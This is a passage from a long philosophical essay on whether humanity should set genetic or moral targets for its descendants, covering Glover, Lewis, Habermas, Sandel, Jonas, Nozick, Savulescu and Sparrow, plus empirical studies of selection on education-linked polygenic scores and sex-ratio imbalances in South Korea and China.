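By the 1980s biologists could alter genes directly in the laboratory, and philosophers started to ask what people should do if that power ever extended to humans. Jonathan Glover took up the question in *What Sort of People Should There Be?* (1984). Looking back on the book in *Genetic Ethics and Neuroethics*, he asks whether evolution left us with a nature prone to war and torture, and whether our brains limit what we can understand. If so, there is a case for changing ourselves, and he did not think the labels "eugenics" and "playing God" were enough to answer it.

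Some readers took the book for a manifesto. Glover finds this ironic, because he was at least as worried about the targets people might choose. His example is a benevolent programme to satisfy as many desires as possible. It could succeed by altering people until they wanted only what they already had. Nobody would be frustrated, but people would have lost the activities and relationships through which they now express themselves and shape one another. Glover thinks that all value derives from the lives of conscious beings, but he doesn't think that pleasant experience is the only thing that makes those lives good. (He came to favour a mixed system, in which parents choose within limits that society sets.)

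The philosopher John Harris is more enthusiastic. He argues that we are moving from natural evolution to what he calls "enhancement evolution", in which people's aims decide which traits spread. Practical Ethics' *Humane Evolution*, a blog post on an article by Harris, describes some advantages of this change. Natural selection makes a population resistant to bird flu through the deaths of those who are vulnerable, whereas people can develop a vaccine. People can also prepare for changes they expect, while natural selection can respond only to changes that have already happened. The post even argues that someone who prefers to leave a species alone is taking part in enhancement evolution, because that preference now keeps the species' evolution random.

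These are good arguments about means, since it is better to change without killing the losers and to foresee the result. But they don't settle which ends to pursue. Practical Ethics concedes that the ends of enhancement evolution "may still be problematic".

### Making people morally better

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have proposed a more specific target. They argued in a 2008 article and in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that humanity urgently needs to improve its moral dispositions, by biomedical means if safe ones can be found.

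Persson and Savulescu start from the claim that it is easier to do harm than good. Almost anyone with a car could kill several people, but few of us will ever have the chance to save as many. Science increases this power to harm, and it may soon let a small group do damage from which humanity could never recover. Meanwhile, our moral psychology is suited to life in small bands with simple tools. We care most about people close to us and about the near future, and a thousand deaths do not move us a thousand times as much as one. Making people cleverer without making them morally better would therefore add to the danger. Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen altruism and a sense of justice, using biomedical methods in addition to ordinary moral education.

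Harris, who supports most other kinds of enhancement, objected in 2011 that treatments to make people more moral would threaten our freedom. He quoted *Paradise Lost*, where God says that he made man able to stand, "though free to fall". Harris argued that if a treatment makes wrongdoing impossible, people no longer choose to do right and deserve no credit for it. He also doubted that anyone could dampen a bad disposition without damaging a good one. A strong aversion to violence might stop someone from committing murder, but it might also stop a bystander from tackling a murderer. He preferred to improve people's knowledge and reasoning.

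Persson and Savulescu replied that a morally enhanced person would act for the same reasons as the best people do now. We don't think that someone is less free because she is too kind to enjoy cruelty. Their reply seems right about treatments that only make people care more. But they also defended an imagined "God Machine" that reads everyone's intentions and changes a person's mind only when they are about to do something terrible, such as commit murder. They accepted that this takes away some freedom and thought that preventing the murders could be worth it. Harris's objection applies much better to the machine, but anyone who rejects the machine has to explain why a murderer's freedom to choose matters more than the victim's life.

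Even if freedom is safe, altruism and justice can conflict. A mother who gives her son a job over a better candidate is being altruistic and unjust. A treatment that strengthened both motives would not resolve this conflict, and one that strengthened only altruism might lead more parents to hire their children over better candidates.

### Picking the wrong thing to select

Huxley doubted that even the keenest judge of character, given a hundred boys and girls under fourteen, could pick out which to keep as future good citizens and which to chloroform as sure to be "stupid, idle, or vicious". The qualities of a good citizen, he wrote, are much harder to see than those of a puppy or a calf. Many appear only under the demands of adult life, and by then people may already have had children. Genetic tests remove part of this difficulty by giving some information about an embryo, but only about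 traits that researchers have measured in adults. Someone still has to decide which of those traits make a good citizen.

Muller's choice of models shows how much that decision depends on who makes it. When he wrote *Out of the Night*, he was a communist sympathiser who had moved to the Soviet Union, and he listed Lenin and Marx alongside Newton, Leonardo and Beethoven as people whose inborn quality most of the population might come to share. Indiana University Libraries' *Hermann J. Muller* recounts that he left in 1937, while the followers of Trofim Lysenko were taking over Soviet genetics. He later resigned from the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Critics often say that his later lists of ideal donors omitted Lenin and Marx. The timescale matters more than the exact names, because Muller thought genetic improvement would take a century or two, and his own view of the Soviet Union changed within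 about a decade.

Even people who agree on what they value may measure it badly. In 1996 William Muir, an animal geneticist at Purdue University, published an experiment on laying hens. Breeders had usually chosen hens by how many eggs each one laid. But hens in shared cages peck one another, sometimes to death, so a hen can lay many eggs at her cage-mates' expense. Muir housed hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a whole, based on how the group did.

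| | Second generation | Fourth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within the year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen at the start of the year | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living about twice as long. Their laying rate while alive rose by roughly a third. By the fourth generation, the selected hens died no more often than unselected hens that lived alone and so couldn't be pecked.

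Muir's 1996 study compared hens bred from the best cages with unselected hens, although people often retell it as a comparison with hens bred from the best individuals. It therefore does not measure how much harm individual selection had done, but it does show that what looks like a trait of one animal can depend on how she treats the others. The signatories of the 1939 manifesto had the same worry about people. If parents or governments selected for income, they might get more inventors, but also more people who are good at taking credit for others' inventions.

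Muir's improved target was still egg production. The hens benefited because deaths reduced a cage's output. If a painful condition had increased output without killing any hens, the new method would have selected for it.

### One trait, a weighted list or a minimum

People who want to set a target for humanity can try to increase a single trait, add several traits together weighted by their importance, or require everyone to reach some minimum. Suppose that three possible populations have the following invented scores, out of ten, on the manifesto's three objectives.

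| | Health | Intelligence | Fellow-feeling | Average, equal weights | Average, intelligence counted twice | At least 4 on everything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population P | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | 6.75 | No |
| Population Q | 6 | 5 | 8 | 6.3 | 6.0 | Yes |
| Population R | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | Yes |

A single trait is the easiest target to measure and to select for. If the trait is intelligence, P wins easily, and its people's lack of fellow-feeling doesn't count against it. A broader target, such as total well-being, doesn't remove this problem. Of the three futures described earlier, Future A has 60 billion units of well-being and Future B has 45 billion. Future C has a trillion if its digital successors are conscious, so even a 10% chance that they are gives it an expected total of 100 billion. Someone whose only target was total well-being would choose C and accept a 90% chance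 that it contains no conscious beings.

A weighted list counts every trait on it, but someone has to set the weights. With equal weights, population Q ranks above population P, but doubling the weight on intelligence reverses the order. Two people could agree on every fact about these populations, and on which traits matter, and still disagree about which to aim for. A weighted average also lets a high score on one trait make up for almost any failure on another, so with enough weight on intelligence, brilliant people with no sympathy for others would rank highest.

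A minimum prevents that. It also suits people who are surer about what would be terrible than about what would be best, and it requires less agreement, since people with very different ideals might all reject a future without consciousness or affection. But P fails if the minimum is 4 and passes if it is 3, and it is hard to justify choosing one over the other. A minimum also doesn't rank Q above R, since both pass, even though the people of Q are better off in every respect.

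## The view that no one should set a target for their descendants

Because it is so hard to choose a target well, people might decide not to set one for their descendants. C. S. Lewis, Jürgen Habermas, Michael Sandel and Hans Jonas all defended something close to this view. They feared a bad choice, but most of them also thought that even a well-chosen target could wrong the people who had to live with it.

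### Lewis on power over posterity

Lewis, the literary scholar who later wrote the Narnia books, gave the lectures that became *The Abolition of Man* in 1943. He imagined an age in which eugenics, conditioning before birth and propaganda based on a perfect psychology let people make their descendants whatever they pleased. His first argument is about power:

1. If one generation can decide what all later generations will be like, the later ones are subject to its power.
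2. Within that generation, only a few people will actually do the deciding.
3. So humanity's power to remake itself is really the power of a few people over everyone who comes after them.

Lewis supposed that one century, perhaps the thirtieth, would dominate all the rest. Later generations might inherit wonderful machines, but they would be weaker than their ancestors, who had already decided how their descendants would use those machines.

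Lewis's argument assumes that descendants cannot undo their ancestors' changes. If people in the thirty-first century dislike being tall, they can use the same technology to have shorter children. A change in what people want is much harder to reverse, because people with the new wants may see nothing to correct. The argument is therefore stronger against changing people's values than against changing their bodies.

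His second argument is about values. Lewis used "the Tao" to mean the basic morality that he believed the world's great traditions share. Earlier teachers also tried to shape children, but they thought the morality they taught applied to themselves too. The "Conditioners" of the future would instead decide what kind of conscience people should have.

1. To choose other people's values, the Conditioners need a reason to prefer some values to others.
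2. Every value they could appeal to is one they are deciding whether to keep, so it cannot settle the choice.
3. They can therefore only follow whichever of their impulses is strongest, and they owe those impulses to things like heredity and digestion.

Lewis concluded that humanity's conquest of nature would end in nature's conquest of humanity.

The second premise is too strong. People can question one value while relying on others. Someone who wonders whether her grandchildren would be better off less jealous can still rely on her ideas of kindness and fairness. Lewis expected his critics to say that the Conditioners could promote what most people like. He asked why they would work hard for posterity if they regarded duty as a mere product of conditioning. But learning where a feeling came from doesn't usually destroy it. Parents who have read about the hormones behind parental love still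 get up at night to care for their babies. The Conditioners would at least have values to start from, although whether any set of values can fairly judge its replacement is a harder problem.

### Habermas on being someone's design

Habermas, a German philosopher, worried about much smaller projects than Lewis's. In *The Future of Human Nature*, which came out in German in 2001, he considered parents who choose some of their child's genetic traits. His argument goes roughly like this:

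1. People can be equals only if each can see herself as the author of her own life, and nobody has decided in advance what another is to be.
2. Parents who design a child decide part of this in advance, for their own reasons, and the child cannot take it back or do the same to them.
3. So a designed person cannot stand as an equal to her designers.

The strongest reply is that upbringing also shapes people without their consent. Nobody agrees to their first language or their parents' religion, and a child who hears no language in her early years may never fully learn one. Habermas answered that a teenager can dispute her parents' expectations and reject them, but she can't do either with a gene. She can still reject the expectation behind the gene, though. If her parents gave her a good ear for music because they wanted a violinist, she can become a plumber instead. Someone who got her genes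 by chance didn't choose them either, and is no more able to reject them.

The remaining objection is that another person chose the child's traits on purpose, and sometimes that matters a great deal. Suppose that parents made their daughter docile so that she would look after them in old age. She would have a grievance that a naturally docile person does not, and they would also have made her less likely to voice it. If they had instead given her a better memory, she could use it for whatever she liked. Habermas therefore has a good case against choosing traits that tie a child to someone else's plan, but a much weaker one against choosing traits that help with almost any plan.

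Allen Buchanan, an American philosopher who has written several books on enhancement, also denies that equality depends on people having similar abilities. In his view, everyone who can give reasons and respond to them has the same moral status, however well they do it. If he is right, designed people would be our equals, although some people might not treat them that way.

### Sandel on giftedness

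Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, is more concerned with the attitude of the people who choose. He set out his view in *The Case against Perfection*, a 2004 essay that he later expanded into a book.

1. It is an important part of being a parent, and of living well generally, to accept some things as given. Sandel calls this being "open to the unbidden", a phrase he took from the theologian William F. May.
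2. People who choose their children's traits are trying to master what they should accept, and as the practice spreads, this openness will disappear.
3. So there is something wrong with choosing them, even if no child comes to any harm.

Sandel thinks the loss would extend beyond the family. Successful people who see their talents as partly luck have a reason to share with the less lucky. If parents chose all those talents, the successful might come to think they owed nothing to anyone else.

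Frances Kamm, a moral philosopher, replied in 2005 that nature also gives us cancer cells and tornadoes, and we have no duty to honour them. She argued that parents may want a cleverer child for the child's sake, without any desire for mastery, and that even if their motive is bad, their action may still be permissible. They can hope for certain qualities beforehand and love whichever child they get, much as people look for certain qualities in a partner and then come to love a particular person.

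Buchanan points out that human nature includes cruelty as well as sympathy, so we need some other standard for deciding which parts to preserve. He also thinks complete mastery is unrealistic, because genetic choices would still leave most of a child's life unpredictable.

These replies defeat the claim that choosing a child's traits is always wrong. They are less effective against Sandel's complaint about parents who treat a child as a project, as some already do with tutors and tennis coaches. Kamm's own worry, that people who designed other people would lack imagination, gives him some support. She thought they would ask for the few good qualities they already knew about, whereas chance sometimes produces a kind of person nobody would have thought to ask for.

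### Jonas on gambling with humanity

Jonas, a German-born philosopher, mainly feared that humanity would lose something it could never get back. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that technology had given people power over whether human beings would exist in the future and what they would be like.

1. Everyone gambles a little with other people's interests, because nobody can foresee all the effects of what they do.
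2. But nobody may stake everything that others have, and for future people that includes the existence of humanity and whatever makes a life human.
3. Nobody can reliably predict the long-term effects of remaking human beings.
4. So we may not remake them for the sake of improvement, and when a hopeful forecast conflicts with a frightening one, we should act on the frightening one.

Suppose that some change has a 99% chance of permanently doubling everyone's well-being and a 1% chance of ending humanity. Someone who cared only about the expected total would accept, since that total would nearly double. Jonas would refuse. He pointed out that natural evolution proceeds by small steps and can tolerate many mistakes, while technology makes the change in a few enormous steps.

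Jonas allowed that a statesman might risk his nation's existence to save it from destruction, but never to make it greater. This exception causes trouble for his view because Persson and Savulescu recommend moral enhancement for the same kind of reason, to prevent a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. If they are right about the danger, leaving human nature alone also risks everything. Jonas could answer that their remedy puts human nature at risk, but his rule of acting on the worse forecast gives little guidance when both forecasts are terrible.

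### The reversal test

Jonas gave losses priority over gains on principle, but many people do so out of habit. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) argue that this habit explains much of the opposition to human enhancement. They call it "status quo bias", wrongly judging an option to be better because we already have it.

One of their examples is a survey of electricity customers in California, some with a reliable supply and others with an unreliable one. Researchers asked both groups to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the reliable group, 60% preferred what they had, and fewer than 6% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the unreliable group, 58% preferred what they had, and fewer than 6% chose the reliable service. It would be quite a coincidence if most customers in each group happened to have the supply that suited them.

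Suppose someone says it would be bad to make everyone slightly more intelligent, because people would get bored more easily or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord would ask her whether it would be good to make everyone slightly less intelligent. If she says no, she must think our present level is better than the levels just above and below it. Few of the many possible levels can be like that, so she should explain why ours is. If she can't, we have reason to suspect that she prefers our level because it is the one we already have.

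Sometimes there is a good reason to keep a trait as it is. Natural selection has probably made the human heart about the right size for the body. Making everyone four inches taller would mean replacing a lot of clothes and vehicles for no obvious benefit. Our present intelligence is harder to defend in this way. A bigger brain needed more food when our ancestors had little, and it made birth more dangerous, but supermarkets and caesarean sections have made those problems matter less.

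The opponent could also say that the change itself would be too disruptive or too risky. Bostrom and Ord answer with a second thought experiment. A poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage, but scientists have a safe treatment that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for it. Most of us would take the treatment. Years later the poison is about to clear, and everyone will become cleverer than people were before it came. Hardly anyone would want to add more poison to prevent this. But the result is the same as if people had taken the treatment without any poison, so the disruption and risks of being cleverer can't have been decisive.

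The test is a good answer to people who think that any change would be for the worse, but it doesn't refute everyone in this section. Bostrom and Ord concede that Sandel may pass it, because he seems to want parents to have less influence than they have now. They also say that it cannot fully deal with objections about what people may do to one another, such as Habermas's. The test is also less decisive for very large changes. It would be a coincidence if our present level were better than the levels just above and below it, but much less of one if it were better than levels far above and below it.

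The test works for small steps along a scale, but Jonas was mostly worried about huge ones. The test also requires a trait that people can have more or less of, such as intelligence, and "values" are not a single quantity that can be increased or decreased.

### Can people leave evolution alone?

Refusing to set a target looks safest if people would stay as they are without one. Someone who refuses might imagine this will lead to Future A, with its ten billion people much like us.

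Julian Huxley, in *New Bottles for New Wine* (1957), argued that humans cannot avoid directing evolution. He compared humanity to someone suddenly made managing director of evolution without seeking the post. "What is more, he can't refuse the job", Huxley wrote, because humans determine the future direction of evolution whether or not they know it. He described the job as realising human possibilities as fully as possible.

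Huxley was right that we influence evolution. Medicine, cities and contraception all affect who has children and how many survive. But he concluded too quickly that this influence makes it our job to direct evolution. People who heat their homes with coal change the climate, which gives them a reason to find out what effect they are having and to stop if it is dangerous, but doesn't entitle them to choose the temperature for everyone else.

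People often summarize Huxley's point as "not choosing is also a choice." That is true once we know roughly what will happen and could do something about it, because we are then responsible for letting it happen. The point is a serious problem for Jonas, who cared about outcomes. Habermas can answer it more easily, because he objected to one person deciding what another should be, and nobody decides this when a population changes by accident.

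### Selection in Iceland

A large Icelandic study shows how such an accidental change can work. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) gave each of 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990 a "polygenic score". The score adds up small contributions from about 620,000 places in the genome, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with years of schooling. They took the weights from studies of 278,948 people outside Iceland, so that Icelandic data would not bias the result. The score explained only 3.7% of the variation in schooling among Icelanders.

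They then counted the children of 109,120 of these people, all born by 1975. Women had 0.084 fewer children on average for each standard deviation higher they scored, or about one fewer child for every twelve women. The figure for men was 0.054. Mothers also had their first child about seven months later for each standard deviation. Births to mothers aged 21 or younger account for the gap in numbers. Without those births, high and low scorers had about equally many children.

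One might think that high scorers simply spent longer at school. But among women with the same amount of education, those with higher scores still had fewer children. (Men with more education had slightly more children than other men with the same score.)

Women in the study had 2.84 children on average, and a mother passes on half her genes, so the mothers' contribution lowers the next generation's average score by about 0.084 ÷ 2 ÷ 2.84, or 0.015 standard deviations. After adding the fathers and allowing for high scorers having children later, Kong and colleagues estimated that the average score falls by 0.010 standard deviations per decade. Among people born since 1940, the average score fell by about 0.012 per decade, which is consistent with that estimate.

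The fall looked steeper among people born earlier, partly because people with high scores tend to live longer, so the oldest people who survived to give a sample scored higher than their generation as a whole. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* describes the general difficulty that samples of older people miss parents who have died, and samples of young people miss the children they will have later.

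The score captures only part of the genetic influence on schooling. Kong and colleagues guessed that the full influence might explain 30% of the variation. If the unmeasured part affects fertility and test scores as the measured part does, the genetic change would lower average IQ by about 0.3 points per decade. But an analysis of earlier studies found that measured IQ rose about ten times as fast between 1932 and 1978, by about 3 points per decade. Most researchers attribute this rise, known as the Flynn effect, to changes in people's surroundings. Kong and colleagues had no data on whether it was equally large in Iceland.

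### Later studies

Later work mostly finds the same direction, but the size and causes are still uncertain. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, studied 33 polygenic scores in 409,629 British people of European descent. In two successive generations, scores that predicted more education, higher earnings and better health also predicted fewer children. Volunteers for such studies are not typical of the population, and correcting for this made the estimated effects 48% larger on average.

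Most of the selection took place among poorer and less educated people, younger parents and people living without a partner. Among women who first gave birth at 22 or later, the direction reversed. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui suggest an economic reason. Someone who can earn more can better afford children, but also gives up more income by staying at home with them. The lost income seems to matter more among people with low incomes, while the two effects roughly balance among richer people. They conclude that it is probably too early to tell whether selection matters much for population averages.

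*Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans* (Hugh-Jones and Edwards, 2024) tested this economic explanation on 8,827 white Americans, using the numbers of their siblings and grandchildren to cover three generations. In each generation, people with genetic scores associated with less education tended to have more children. The explanation predicts that this selection should be stronger among people who are poorer, unmarried, less educated or younger when they become parents. It was stronger among poorer and unmarried people, but not clearly so in the other two groups.

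After correcting for the inaccuracy of the scores, Hugh-Jones and Edwards estimated a genetic decline of about 0.6 IQ points per generation, which they called a guess. Selection on some health traits, such as asthma and depressive symptoms, seemed at least as strong. IQ, schooling and life expectancy all rose over the same period, although selection was apparently pushing the other way, so the researchers think environmental change has had a much stronger effect.

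Other populations differ more. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that selection on education ran in opposite directions in men and women, as several Nordic studies had found. It also cites a Wisconsin study in which genes associated with education reduced the number of children only in men, whereas in Iceland the effect was stronger in women.

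These studies undermine the idea that a society can keep its descendants from changing by having no plan for them. The trend depends on schools, wages and the age at which people start families, all of which governments influence for reasons unrelated to genes. The studies do not show that the trend is bad. A variant associated with less schooling and more children is not a worse variant, and the people who had those children may have been glad of them. The trend is also too slow to require urgent action.

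### What the arguments rule out

Taken on its own, Lewis's argument about power would forbid almost any influence on the next generation, because every parent and teacher has power over their children or students. But Lewis approved of good teaching, which he compared to old birds teaching young birds to fly. He objected to people who no longer considered themselves bound by the morality they were choosing for others. The other arguments also leave room for some kinds of influence. The table applies the arguments to five cases, assuming that the parents accept ordinary morality.

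| | Lewis | Habermas | Sandel | Jonas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a child to be honest | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Training a child from age three to be a tennis champion | Allowed | Allowed if she can later give it up | Objectionable | Allowed |
| Editing an embryo to prevent a fatal childhood disease | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Editing an embryo for musical talent | Allowed | Ruled out | Ruled out | Allowed |
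| Permanently replacing everyone's values | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |

Habermas permits the medical edit because we can safely assume that the child would agree to it, and Sandel permits it because he distinguishes healing from mastery. Jonas's column reflects only his argument about gambling, which concerns humanity as a whole. He might well have had other objections to editing a single embryo, and the gambling argument would apply if millions of parents made the same edit before anyone knew its effects.

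Jonas's argument could also require people to interfere. If competition were leading towards Bostrom's society of unconscious machines, humanity's existence would be at stake, and he would have no reason to let the process continue just because nobody had planned it.

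## The view that many separate choices should settle it

Lewis and Habermas feared that some people would decide what others would be like. Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher at Harvard, thought people could choose their children's genes without anyone deciding for humanity, as long as each couple chose for itself. On this view, humanity needs no common target. Its direction would result from millions of separate choices, just as the number of girls named Emma in a country results from what each set of parents chooses.

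### The genetic supermarket

Nozick suggested this in a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He complained that biologists treated genetic engineering as a design problem, that of specifying the best type of person. He suggested they could instead run a "genetic supermarket" that met the orders of prospective parents "within certain moral limits". Its great virtue, he wrote, was that it involved "no centralized decision fixing the future human type(s)".

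Glover (1984), in *What Sort of People Should There Be?*, agreed that leaving the decision to many parents would in many ways be better than giving it to a committee, because any committee has a limited outlook that could restrict human variety, whether its members are scientists or people from other occupations. But he warned that parents follow fashion, so their choices might converge on a few types of people.

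There was an early hint of this at a sperm bank in California founded by the businessman Robert Graham. Glover reprints a 1980 newspaper report that Graham had recruited Nobel prize-winning scientists as donors in the hope of producing highly intelligent children. The journalist David Plotz later found that the bank produced more than 200 children, none of them fathered by a laureate. Graham had moved on to younger donors who were also tall, athletic and good-looking, because his customers wanted them. The customers changed what the bank offered, as Nozick would have hoped, but they all seem to have wanted much the same kind of donor.

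Communities can choose too. Nozick's book ends with a world of many communities, each living by its own ideals, which anyone is free to leave. In 2002 a deaf American couple, Sharon Duchesneau and Candy McCullough, made the news because they had chosen a sperm donor with five generations of deafness in his family. They thought of deafness as a culture rather than a disability. Their son was born deaf, and he will still be deaf if he leaves the deaf community when he grows up. A community that could choose its children's temperaments might choose children who would never want to leave.

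### Liberal eugenics and the best child

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar developed the idea in *Liberal Eugenics* (2004). Sparrow (2011) explains in *A Not-So-New Eugenics* how its defenders distinguish it from the old eugenics, which was coercive and unscientific and aimed at the health of the "race". They say the liberal kind would leave decisions to individuals, rely on good science and aim at the welfare of the people it affects.

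Agar relies on the comparison with upbringing that Habermas rejected. If parents may give a child music lessons to make her musical, he thinks they may use genes for the same purpose. The comparison also lets liberal eugenics limit parents' choices without setting a goal for them. Parents may not raise a child so that she can live in only one way, and they may not choose her genes to do that either.

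In a 2001 article, Julian Savulescu argued that parents should select, out of the possible children they could have, the one they can expect to have "the best life, or at least as good a life as the others", given the relevant information available. He called this principle "procreative beneficence". If a couple has two embryos that are alike except that one has a predisposition to asthma, he says they should implant the other one. He applies the same reasoning to genes unrelated to disease, such as any that affect intelligence. He thinks other people may try to persuade the couple but may not force them. In a later version, written with Guy Kahane, parents have only "a significant moral reason" to choose the best child, and other reasons can outweigh it.

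Savulescu defines the "best life" as the one with the most well-being, but he doesn't commit himself to a theory of well-being. Different theories could give parents different advice. If well-being is pleasure, they should look for a cheerful temperament. Sparrow points out that if it is getting what you want, they could choose a child with low ambitions. If it consists of things like knowledge and friendship, someone has to defend the list. Savulescu can reply that a good memory is useful on almost any theory, and this kind of reply is probably right for many traits.

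Sparrow had made a simpler objection in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics* (2007), that having some reason to want the best for your children doesn't oblige you to produce the best child possible. Even the best parents don't do everything they think would be best for their children, and few would move house for a slightly better school.

### Why choosing another embryo makes no one worse off

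Suppose the couple implants the embryo with the predisposition, and their daughter Anna develops asthma. If they had chosen the other embryo, they would have had a different child, and Anna would never have existed. So if her life is worth living, their choice has not made her worse off. It hasn't made the other child worse off either, because that child never existed.

Derek Parfit, a philosopher at Oxford, called this the "non-identity problem" in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). We normally think that harming people means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, but nobody in Anna's case is worse off in that way.

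If parents instead ignore a hazard in their home that gives a healthy child asthma, that child has an obvious complaint, because they would have been better off without the hazard. Yet in both cases a child has asthma where there could have been a child without it. Parfit thought we could call Anna's case worse even though it is worse for nobody. He suggested that when the same number of people will exist either way, the outcome is worse if those people are worse off than the people who could have existed instead. Procreative beneficence gives parents much the same rule.

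The non-identity problem explains how Savulescu can say that parents ought to choose the best child while leaving them free not to. John Stuart Mill held that the state may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. If choosing the worse embryo harms no one, then by Mill's principle the state may not stop parents from choosing it, even though they act wrongly.

It also poses a problem for Habermas. If parents selected an embryo to get a docile daughter, she could not say that a different choice would have left her better off. She could still say that they had used her for their own comfort, which may be wrong even if it doesn't make her worse off.

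The problem doesn't arise for every genetic choice. Germline editing, which most countries with rules on it forbid in pregnancies, changes an embryo that would probably have become the same person anyway, so it can harm that person by making them worse off than they would have been. Parfit's rule applies only when the same number of people would exist in each outcome, so it cannot rank Future A, with ten billion people, against Future B, with five billion.

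### If everyone chose the best child

A choice that makes no child worse off can still affect everybody else. Sparrow argues that if parents obeyed procreative beneficence, their separate choices would lead to a single type of child:

1. In any given environment, one set of genes nearly always offers a better expected life than another.
2. The prejudices of a society are part of the environment its children grow up in.
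3. So parents in the same society should all aim for the same type of child, and in a prejudiced society it should be the type that the prejudice favours.

Sparrow thinks that in most of Europe, North America and Australia, the child with the best prospects would be a tall white boy, probably with blond hair and blue eyes. He adds that, by the same reasoning, a couple should implant a stranger's spare embryo if it has better prospects than any of their own, and everyone might end up with a strong reason to have genetically identical children.

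Savulescu says we should respond to injustice by changing society rather than genes. Sparrow answers that one couple can't end racism, but they can affect how much of it their own child will suffer. If they accept a worse life for their child to make society more diverse, they are putting a social goal ahead of the child's welfare, which is what people disliked about the old eugenics. The comparison is unfair, because declining to select for skin colour is very different from sterilising people by force. But Savulescu needs a reason from outside his principle why parents shouldn't select for skin colour.

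The first premise is weaker than it looks, because a musician's life and an athlete's may be good in different ways, with neither better than the other. Sparrow thinks most apparent ties only reflect our ignorance. But the principle tells parents to go by the information they have, so parents who can't tell which life is better are free to choose either. The pressure towards one type would therefore be weak now and get stronger as the tests improved.

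Nozick and Agar can accept all this, since neither tells parents to choose the best child. But parents want their children to do well even without being told to, and their children will have to do well in society as it exists.

### When everyone gains and nobody does

Taller men tend to earn more, and some of the advantage seems to come from being taller than other people. Suppose a couple's sons would, on average, be of average height for the country, and the couple picks an embryo that becomes a man 3 centimetres taller than that. Men's heights have a standard deviation of roughly 7 centimetres, so this son is taller than about two-thirds of men instead of half. If every couple does the same, the average rises by 3 centimetres and he is again taller than only about half of men, even though all the parents have paid for IVF and all the sons need a little more food.

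A couple who refused would now have a son shorter than two-thirds of men. So each couple has a reason to select for height whatever the others do, even if all the couples would prefer that nobody did.

Other traits also benefit people who don't have them. Sparrow imagines a gene that gives strong but incomplete protection against an infectious disease. Each child who has it also protects the others, and if too few have it, an epidemic could reach even the children who do. Intelligence is somewhere in between. It can help someone win one of the limited places at a famous university, but it can also lead to a cure that helps people who had no part in finding it.

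Glover gives a more worrying example than height. Some parents may think that pushy, selfish children will get on better. If enough parents act on this, others who would have preferred gentle children may feel they have to do the same. With height, the children would end up about where they started, but here they would have to live among more selfish people. Sparrow suspects that this kind of competition, rather than religious opposition, will decide how people use these technologies, because parents will eventually feel they have no choice.

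### Boys and girls

Parents have already made one such choice on a large scale. Without sex selection, mothers have about 105 boys for every 100 girls. When ultrasound became cheap in South Korea in the 1980s, couples who wanted a son could find out the sex of a fetus and abort a girl. According to Statistics Korea, the ratio reached 116.5 boys per 100 girls in 1990. Among third and later children it was around 200 in the early 1990s, because many couples with only daughters made sure their next child was a boy. The national ratio is now back to about 105.

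China's sex ratio at birth peaked at about 121 boys born per 100 girls in the mid-2000s and was still about 111 in the 2020 census. In 2019 the demographer Fengqing Chao and her colleagues estimated that about 23 million fewer girls had been born worldwide since 1970 than expected, with nearly all of the shortfall in China and India.

These couples mostly got the sons they wanted, but hardly any wanted a generation in which many men would never find a wife. Nozick had considered this problem and suggested that parents could subscribe to a service telling them which sex was in short supply, or that a charity could pay bonuses to even out the numbers. Otherwise, he thought, the ratio could change and new kinds of family would develop. Glover called the book "dotty and brilliant" but did not find this answer reassuring.

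The Korean figures suggest he was right about the information service. A boy born in 1990 would not look for a wife until about 2015, and a couple whose parents were demanding a grandson had little reason to forgo a son because of the future marriage market.

The ratio's later fall is harder to explain. South Korea banned doctors from revealing the sex of a fetus in 1987, and the government later punished some who did. But China and India had bans too, and their ratios stayed high for much longer. Woojin Chung and Monica Das Gupta concluded in 2007 that Koreans had stopped preferring sons mainly because attitudes had changed throughout society, among farmers as well as city people. So separate choices did eventually correct the imbalance, but only because people's preferences had changed.

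Sex is unusually easy to select because a scan is cheap and nearly always right. That is why Korean parents could shift the national sex ratio at birth within a decade.

### Glover's mixed system

Glover proposed to keep the genetic supermarket but regulate it. Parents would initiate changes and public authorities could only veto them, so the power to bring about change would be spread across all parents. He jokingly called rule by a committee of elderly men the Russian model and selling genes through television commercials the American model, and thought his own system might appeal to Western European social democrats.

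He gave two grounds for a veto. The first is harm to the child. His example is a religious sect whose members want children who have a holy symbol on their faces and can't read, so that nothing can corrupt their faith. If the sect selected embryos instead of altering them, he would need a more complicated objection than "harm" because of the non-identity problem. The second ground is an overall result that most people don't want, such as too few girls or too much selfishness.

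The second ground makes it hard to keep the authorities neutral. A government can restore equal numbers of boys and girls without judging either sex better, but if it stops the population from becoming more selfish, it is judging unselfish people to be better. Glover considered allowing governments to preserve the present proportion of altruistic people but not to increase it, and he doubted that anyone could defend that boundary. Bostrom and Ord's reversal test explains the difficulty, because it would be odd if we already had exactly the right amount of altruism.

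Glover accepted that a mixed system would sometimes favour one type of person over another. He wanted such decisions to be few, but conceded that avoiding a great catastrophe or securing a huge benefit might justify a central decision.

Glover's system also can't stop parents from all making the same mistake. They might choose physical and intellectual abilities and forget about a sense of humour. Or they might not notice how much emotional warmth matters to them until they had produced a generation without it, which he thought one of the worst possibilities imaginable. A veto helps only if the officials notice what the parents have missed, and since they belong to the same generation, they may miss it too.

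### What embryo selection can deliver

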